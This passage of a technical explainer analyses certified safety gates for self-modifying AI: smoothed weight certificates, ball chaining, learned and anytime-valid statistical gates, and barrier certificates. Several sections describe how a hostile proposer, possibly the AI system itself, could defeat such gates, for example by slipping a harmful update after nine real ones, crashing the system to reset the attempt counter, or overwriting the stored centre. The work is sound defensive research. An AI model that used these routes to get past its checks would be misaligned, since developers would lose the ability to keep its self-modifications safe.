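Cert-LAS adds more noise to layers that change most during fine-tuning and less to the others, keeping the total fixed. The certified region is an ellipsoid that allows larger changes in the noisier layers. Qi and colleagues measure its radius in units of the noise. At the basic noise level, the radius was 1.48, compared with 0.81 when every layer received equal noise. Extra noise widens the region only while the watermark remains strong under that noise. The radius rose to 1.68 with 20% more noise but fell to 1.43 with 40% more.

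The region can sound larger in these units than it is. The basic noise averages 0.01 per weight, so a radius of 1.48 is an ordinary length of about 0.015 in a layer with average noise.

Qi and colleagues also attacked the weights directly. An attack with a length limit of 0.2 completely erased the watermark when they checked the model without noise, but when they checked with noise, they still detected it 96.5% of the time at a limit of 0.8. If those limits are ordinary lengths, they lie far outside the certified region, so the watermark's survival is an experimental result that the proof does not cover.

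### The cost of running with noise

Smoothing works on networks that other methods can't handle, because it only requires running the model. Cohen and colleagues certified ImageNet classifiers in 2019, when no other certified defence had worked at that scale.

Sampling takes most of the computation. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture with 100,000 noisy copies, while a prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* describes tens to hundreds of thousands of samples per input as impractical for large models. A weight certificate can take less computation because it covers a whole benchmark at once. The developer draws the samples once, and the gate then only has to measure each proposed mutation's distance.

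Running the certified system takes more computation than running the original. A 7.6-billion-weight model needs 7.6 billion new random numbers for each fresh copy, and requests that would normally share one set of weights no longer can. The developer could use the same noise for a batch of requests, which keeps the average failure rate the same but makes failures more likely to occur together.

Noise also makes models less accurate. In the ImageNet experiments, raising σ from 0.25 to 1 reduced ordinary accuracy from 67% to 44%. A developer can't extend the guarantee indefinitely by adding noise, because p eventually falls.

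### Training for a wider basin

If the smoothed score stays the same, doubling σ doubles every distance in the guarantee. Larger models make it easier to raise σ without changing the score. Chen and colleagues found that the basin of Qwen2.5-32B was nearly twice as wide as that of the 7B model.

They also trained a small GPT-2 model, with 127 million weights, to tolerate noise, using their optimiser GO, which adds Gaussian noise to the weights before computing each gradient. They then fine-tuned this model and an ordinary one on new data and measured each model's loss on its original training text. A lower loss means the model still predicts that text better.

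| Change to the weights | Ordinary model | GO model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.05 | 3.11 |
| Random noise of 0.035 per weight | 7.41 | 3.52 |
| Fine-tuning on web text | 8.53 | 6.69 |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics | 7.64 | 4.57 |
| Fine-tuning on code | 8.07 | 5.18 |

The GO model started slightly worse but forgot much less, which supports training with noise as a practical defence against forgetting. Chen and colleagues go further and call the harm from Gaussian noise an upper bound on the harm from benign fine-tuning. The table contradicts this at equal distances, because fine-tuning moved the weights only a hundredth as far as the noise did and still damaged both models more.

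The experiment doesn't show how much the certificate improved. The theorem applies only to scores between 0 and 1, but prediction loss has no upper limit, and Chen and colleagues report no new certified distance for the GO model. To keep a guarantee of one half after the harmful fine-tuning run, Qwen2.5-7B would need a smoothed score of 0.9 with noise of σ = 0.055, about 18 times the level in their example.

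## Keep the guarantee over many self-modifications

A certified ball covers every mutation inside it, but a system that keeps improving soon reaches the edge. The robot's optimiser nearly reached it after a gain of only 3%.

Redrawing the ball around the new model doesn't by itself extend the certified region. If the system has moved a distance s from the verified centre, the old certificate guarantees only that the new model's margin is at least m − Ls. Dividing this by L gives a new radius of r − s, and a ball of that size around the new model lies inside the old one. To certify models outside the old ball, the developer has to measure the new model's margin, which may be larger than this minimum.

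Scrivens calls the repeated version of this process ball chaining:

1. **Certify.** Run the full safety test on the current model θₖ, measure its margin mₖ and find a constant Lₖ. The radius is rₖ = mₖ/Lₖ.
2. **Move.** Improve the model in small steps, accepting each step that stays within rₖ of θₖ.
3. **Test again.** Take the accepted model with the best performance and run the full safety test on it.
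4. **Rebuild.** Make that model the new centre, and return to step 1 with its own margin and constant.

If every Lₖ is valid, the guarantee passes from one ball to the next. The first centre is safe because it passed the test, and every model accepted in its ball is safe by the ball rule. One of those models becomes the next centre, so the argument repeats. No risk builds up, and the system can move much farther than any single radius, whereas InterContiNet's nested boxes can only shrink.

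With a valid constant, the test in step 3 can't fail, because the model it checks was already certified. The test is there to measure the new margin. A failure would therefore prove that the constant, the old margin or the code was wrong, which casts doubt on every model accepted since the previous test. The developer should return to the last verified centre and find the error before continuing. (This doesn't apply to the Qwen2.5-7B chain, where the test ran on models outside the ball.)

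### What an adversarial proposer could exploit

The proposer is whatever suggests the mutations, such as an optimiser, an attacker or the AI system itself. It can't get an unsafe model past a valid chain, but if something in the chain is wrong, it has more opportunities to exploit the error than it would in a single ball.

Each new ball needs a new constant L, which adds another chance of underestimating it. The proposer also influences where L is estimated next, because its mutations determine the next centre. It could steer towards weights that look insensitive under random probes but have one very steep direction.

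Step 3 tests only the best-performing model. If L is too low, an unsafe model could run for several steps and be replaced before the next test. A proposer that needs to cause harm only once may therefore succeed even if the final model passes.

The safety test puts the robot through the same 100 journeys every time. A single small ball in parameter space leaves little room to change behaviour on other journeys, but a long chain of balls removes that limit. The proposer could gradually reach a model that is safe on all 100 journeys and dangerous elsewhere, even though every certificate along the way was correct.

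A hostile proposer can use up the margin even when the chain is valid. Suppose the margin is 1 and the measured quantity falls at exactly L per unit in the harmful direction. Moving 95% of the way to the edge of the certified ball leaves a margin of 0.05, and doing the same in the next ball leaves 0.0025. The model stays safe, but the radius is now 1/400 of the original, so improvement almost stops. If the true slope were 20% higher than L, the first move would have made the model unsafe.

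### Scrivens's chains

Scrivens tried chaining on the robot that crosses a plane and on Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm that reaches for a target. A third experiment added two round obstacles to the arm's workspace. The improvements in the table are averages over five runs with different random seeds, while the margins, radii and distances come from one run of each experiment.

| | Robot on a plane | Reacher | Reacher with obstacles |
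|---|---|---|---|
| Balls × steps in each | 10 × 50 | 10 × 40 | 10 × 40 |
| Improvement | 10.4% | 4.31 reward | 3.21 reward |
| Margin, first to last ball | 0.357 to 0.050 | 2.88 to 5.61 | 0.046 to 0.001 |
| Radius, first to last ball | 0.0499 to 0.0070 | 0.074 to 0.780 | 0.084 to 0.005 |
| Final distance from start, in first radii | 2.4 | 19 | 3.8 |

Every chain used a sampled constant with the usual safety factor of 2.5. The mathematically derived constants come from a separate experiment on controller size, and Scrivens reports none for Reacher. For the robot's 240 weights, the derived radius was about a thirteenth of the sampled one. At that size, covering the same distance would take more than 100 balls instead of 10.

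The margin grew on Reacher because the safety test measured average reward, the same quantity the optimiser was improving. Scrivens's conclusion that "improvement makes the system safer" therefore follows largely from how this experiment defines safety.

In the other two experiments, safety meant avoiding obstacles, and the margin fell as performance rose. The run with the arm and obstacles gained most of its reward early, reaching −9.8 by the sixth ball and staying there, to one decimal place, for the last four. Over the same period, the margin fell from 0.007 to 0.001, so the run lost most of its remaining margin for almost no visible gain in reward.

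A developer can prevent this by setting a minimum margin m_min and using the radius (m − m_min)/L. With a valid L, no accepted model can go below the minimum. A minimum of 0.02 would have stopped this run at a reward of about −10, with most of the improvement already made. Scrivens expects margins to approach zero when an optimiser pushes against a constraint, yet describes chaining as "unbounded", which ten balls can't establish. If each ball leaves the same fraction of the margin and L stays constant, the radii form a shrinking geometric series, so the total distance stays below a fixed limit however many balls the chain has.

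### Six false acceptances

One of the five runs with obstacles produced the six false acceptances in 400 checks mentioned earlier. A sound gate would have had none, so a constant or a margin must have been wrong. When the margin is only a few thousandths, a small error in either is enough to cause a false acceptance.

A second run may also have failed. Scrivens reports no false acceptances in the other four runs, which would make the average 1.2 per run. But the paper gives an average of 1.4, a standard deviation of 2.6 and a rate of 0.35%, or seven in 2,000 checks. Six false acceptances in one run and one in another would match all three figures.

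The optimiser made these mutations to increase reward and reached unsafe models by accident, so the rate of six in 400 is a poor estimate of how often an adversary aiming for an obstacle would succeed. A developer who relies on sampled constants should run an adversarial search in every ball, because a failed search in one ball is weak evidence about the next.

The chain on the plane had no reported false acceptances, but it shows how unreliable the constants can be. Dividing each margin by its radius gives the constant, including the safety factor. It was 6.0 in the fifth ball and 22 in the sixth, although the sixth centre lay inside the fifth ball. Even without the safety factor, the largest effect observed from the sixth centre was about 8.8 per unit, which is more than the constant of 6.0 used for the fifth ball. Those probes started from a different centre and may have left the fifth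 ball, so they don't prove that it contained an unsafe model. But the estimate grew by a factor of 3.7 between neighbouring centres, which is more than the safety factor of 2.5.

### The limit on learned gates

Because valid constants are hard to find, a developer might prefer a gate that learns to recognise unsafe mutations. As explained earlier, a gate that accepts a share δ of unsafe mutations can accept at most C × δ^β of the safe ones. Scrivens's proof is short:

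1. Let x be the features that the gate uses, and let h(x) be how many times more common x is among safe mutations than among unsafe ones.
2. The share of safe mutations accepted is the average of h(x) over unsafe mutations, counting only those the gate accepts.
3. Hölder's inequality, a standard limit on the average of a product, bounds this by (average of h^α)^(1/α) × δ^(1−1/α), for any α above 1 for which the average is finite.
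4. The first factor doesn't depend on the gate, so call it C. The exponent β is 1 − 1/α, which is less than 1.

The limit is severe when safe and unsafe mutations look alike. Suppose a feature has a normal distribution in each group, and the two averages are Δ standard deviations apart. A gate that accepts a share δ of unsafe mutations can then accept at most a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + Δ) of safe ones. Scrivens measured separations between 0.059 and 0.091 on three simulated systems. At 0.091, a gate that accepts 1% of unsafe mutations can accept only about 1.3% of safe ones, which is hardly better than choosing at random. A separation of 2 would raise this to 37%.

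Because of this bound, improvement eventually stops if δₙ, the false-acceptance rate at step n, falls at least as fast as 1/n^p for some p > 1. The two groups must overlap enough for C to stay finite at a suitable β.

The proof doesn't cover risk that falls more slowly, such as δₙ = 1/(n ln² n). The sum of δₙ is finite, but the sum of δₙ^β is infinite for every β below 1, so the bound no longer implies that improvement must stop. With the two normal distributions above, the best gate would accept infinitely many safe mutations. But at the separations Scrivens measured, it would accept them far too slowly to help any real system.

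A second theorem covers every schedule over a fixed number of steps. With the same normal distributions, a separation of 1 and a total risk of 1, a learned gate can accept the equivalent of at most 87 safe mutations in a million steps. Scrivens compares this with about 500,000 for a ball gate. The comparison favours the ball gate because it assumes mutations small enough for the ball to accept half of them. It also counts accepted mutations regardless of how little each one improves the system.

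The theorem's most important condition is that the safe and unsafe groups overlap. Under a deterministic safety test, every complete weight vector is either safe or unsafe, so the groups overlap only when the gate receives a summary, such as the 13 statistics that Scrivens computed from each set of weights. The theorem doesn't apply to the ball gate or to a learned gate that uses all the weights. The impossibility therefore results from how little information a gate has, rather than from learning itself. A learned gate that uses all the weights may still perform badly. One deep network given all 240 weights classified its training examples perfectly but later accepted many unsafe mutations.

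### Repeated attempts against a gate

The rate δ has a meaning only for a particular distribution of unsafe mutations. A proposer can change the distribution or simply keep trying. If a gate has δ = 1% and the proposer submits 100 unsafe variants, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%,

if the trials are independent. With 500 variants, it is over 99%.

Real attempts are rarely independent. If the gate always gives the same answer to the same weights, resubmitting a rejected mutation achieves nothing, and small variations on it may fail for the same reason. But the average error rate doesn't limit a proposer that adapts to the gate. One that learns from each rejection can do much better than 63%, and one that can calculate the gate's gradient may need only a few attempts.

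Repeated attempts also add to the total risk in Scrivens's framework. If developers lower δ only after each accepted change, a proposer can make 100 attempts at the same δ, so the schedule has to lower δ after every attempt, including the failures. A sound gate doesn't need a schedule because the risk is zero however many attempts the proposer makes.

### Anytime-valid tests for self-evolving agents

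Several researchers have built statistical gates for self-evolving agents, AI systems that rewrite their own prompts, tools or workflows. The usual rule keeps a change if it scores higher on a small set of problems. Over many rounds, this rule also keeps changes that scored higher only by luck. An anytime-valid test limits that error even if the developer checks the results continuously and stops whenever the evidence looks strong enough.

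ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, treats each test as a series of bets:

1. Run the old and new versions on the same problems, and ignore problems where both are right or both are wrong.
2. Start with a stake of 1. Multiply it by 1.5 when only the new version is right, and by 0.5 when only the old version is right.
3. Accept the change if the stake reaches 20. Reject it if the problems run out first.

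If the new version is no better, the stake can't grow on average, so it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. Eight wins in a row are enough to accept a change.

ZayxShawn tested this on small Qwen2.5 models whose prompts changed from round to round. When no real improvement was available, PACE accepted almost no changes, while the usual rule accepted 13 to 21 per run, of which 72% to 100% were false improvements.

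ZayxShawn states that the 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so the gate could accept up to five of 100 useless candidates on average. Every round also uses the same 40 problems, and the theorem doesn't cover what a proposer learns from them. A proposer that knew the answers could write them into the prompt and pass the test without any general improvement.

In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) limit the error over a whole run. One of their schedules allows attempt k an error of δ/(k(k + 1)), and these amounts add up to δ. With δ = 5%, the first attempt gets 2.5% and the hundredth gets about 0.0005%. Even if the proposer adapts to everything that has happened so far, its chance of ever getting a non-improving change accepted is at most 5%. This guarantee requires valid new test data for each candidate, drawn after the candidate is fixed.

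The protection makes later improvements harder to accept. In a betting test, the first attempt requires a stake of 40 and the hundredth requires about 202,000. Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs without such a test, accepting any change that looked better on eight trial tasks. In 76.5% of the runs, at least one accepted change brought no improvement.

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, chose a less strict target. Their gate, TRUST, limits the expected share of bad updates among those it accepts. They compared it with other gates on three benchmarks and two language models, with five runs of 30 rounds in each of the six settings.

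| Gate | What it limits | Accepted updates that brought no improvement | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep any higher score | Nothing | 45.6% | 23.6 |
| PACE | Chance of error for each candidate | 1.1% | 22.4 |
| TRUST | Expected share of bad updates | 2.8% | 24.8 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, first test | Chance of any error in the run | 0% | 0 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, second test | Chance of any error in the run | 0% | 2.8 |

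The two strictest gates made no errors because they accepted only three updates in total across all runs. The 200 validation examples provided too little evidence to satisfy a strict limit over the whole run.

A limit on the share of bad updates can make it easier for a harmful update to pass. TRUST's formula lowers the test's threshold as the number of accepted updates grows, up to a cap. After nine accepted updates, a candidate can face a threshold one-tenth as high as it would with none, for the same allocation from the error budget. A hostile proposer could therefore submit nine real improvements and then a harmful change, which may be enough for its purpose even if the share of bad updates stays within the limit.

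TRUST also tolerates small losses. In the main experiments, an update counted as bad only if it lowered the true score by at least 10 percentage points. Three accepted updates that each lowered the score by 9 points would lower it by 27 points in total, and none would count as an error. Gao and colleagues found only tiny declines in practice, but they didn't test a proposer designed to cause them.

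*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) proposes a gate that spends a shrinking error budget on each edit. Sengupta warns that the proposer "may exploit residual statistical slack", and the combined method has not been proven safe against such a proposer. Sengupta left this gate out of the live software-engineering experiments because it took too long to run.

All these tests compare average scores. A change that slightly improves 99 answers and makes one disastrous can still raise the average and pass. Measuring average safety instead of average accuracy wouldn't rule out rare failures either.

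### A barrier around a training run

A different approach certifies a whole training run at once. Taheri and Zamani (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness Certificates against Adversarial Attacks*, consider an attacker who may alter the training data within a fixed limit. They look for a barrier certificate, a function B that assigns a number to each set of weights at each step and meets three conditions:

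1. B is at most 1 − ρ for every permitted set of starting weights.
2. B is at least 1 for every unsafe set of weights at the end of training.
3. No training step raises B on average, whatever data the attacker chooses within the limit.

Suppose ρ = 0.95 and B is never negative. B starts at 0.05 or less, and its average never rises. The chance that B reaches 1 at the end is therefore at most 5%, so training ends with safe weights at least 95% of the time. PACE uses the same principle, with the stake in place of B.

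The theorem covers the worst permitted attack, and the 95% refers to randomness in training. Here "safe" means the model's accuracy stays above a threshold. Unlike a certified ball, the barrier allows the weights to move any distance as long as the three conditions hold.

Checking those conditions for every set of weights and every attack is intractable for a realistic network. Taheri and Zamani therefore train a second neural network to serve as B and verify it by sampling. An earlier paper from the same group, Taheri, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2025), *Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, explains the calculation. To show with confidence 1 − β that at most a share ε of cases violate the conditions, they need at least

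N = ln β / ln(1 − ε)

independent samples. For ε = 1% and 99.9% confidence, that is 688 poisoned training runs.

This is the same formula as for a series of safe random mutations, and it has the same weakness against an attacker who searches. Taheri and colleagues describe the result as covering worst-case poisoning with a violation probability of at most ε. The exact barrier theorem supports the worst-case claim, but the sampled check supports only a claim about the sampling distribution.

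Other researchers calculate worst-case limits for training. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) bounds the damage from attackers who adapt while the model learns, and *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) uses exact optimisation. Interval methods can track the possible weights through training, but Taheri and colleagues note that these bounds loosen as training continues.

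The guarantees differ in what they cover completely and what they leave to chance:

| Guarantee | Holds for every | Leaves to chance or averages over |
|---|---|---|
| Ball chain with proven constants | Mutation in each ball, on the listed scenarios | Nothing |
| Exact barrier | Data change within the limit | Randomness in training |
| Barrier checked by sampling | Nothing beyond the samples | Attacks drawn like the samples |
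| ZayxShawn's test | Candidate, tested separately on valid data | Test problems, with a 5% error for each candidate |
| Wu and colleagues' test | Adaptive proposer over the whole run | Test problems, with a total error of δ |
| Gao and colleagues' test | Proposer that meets their limit on bias from reused data | Test problems and the share of bad updates |

### Keep the gate out of the proposer's reach

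These gates work only if the system can't rewrite them. Wu and colleagues put the evaluator, the test data, the certificate code and the record of the error budget in a protected layer that no accepted change may alter.

A ball chain needs the same protection for its stored centre, radius, scenarios and simulator. If the system could replace the stored centre with its current weights, the measured distance would always be zero, and the gate would accept anything.

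A statistical gate's error guarantee depends on its record of past attempts. Suppose a proposer could crash the system after every attempt, and each restart reset the attempt counter. Every attempt would then get the first attempt's error allowance of 2.5%. After 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one false acceptance could reach 92%, instead of staying within the promised 5%.

Developers may still need to improve the gate itself. Wu and colleagues require a separate argument for any such change, because a certificate issued under the old rules doesn't show that the new rules are valid.
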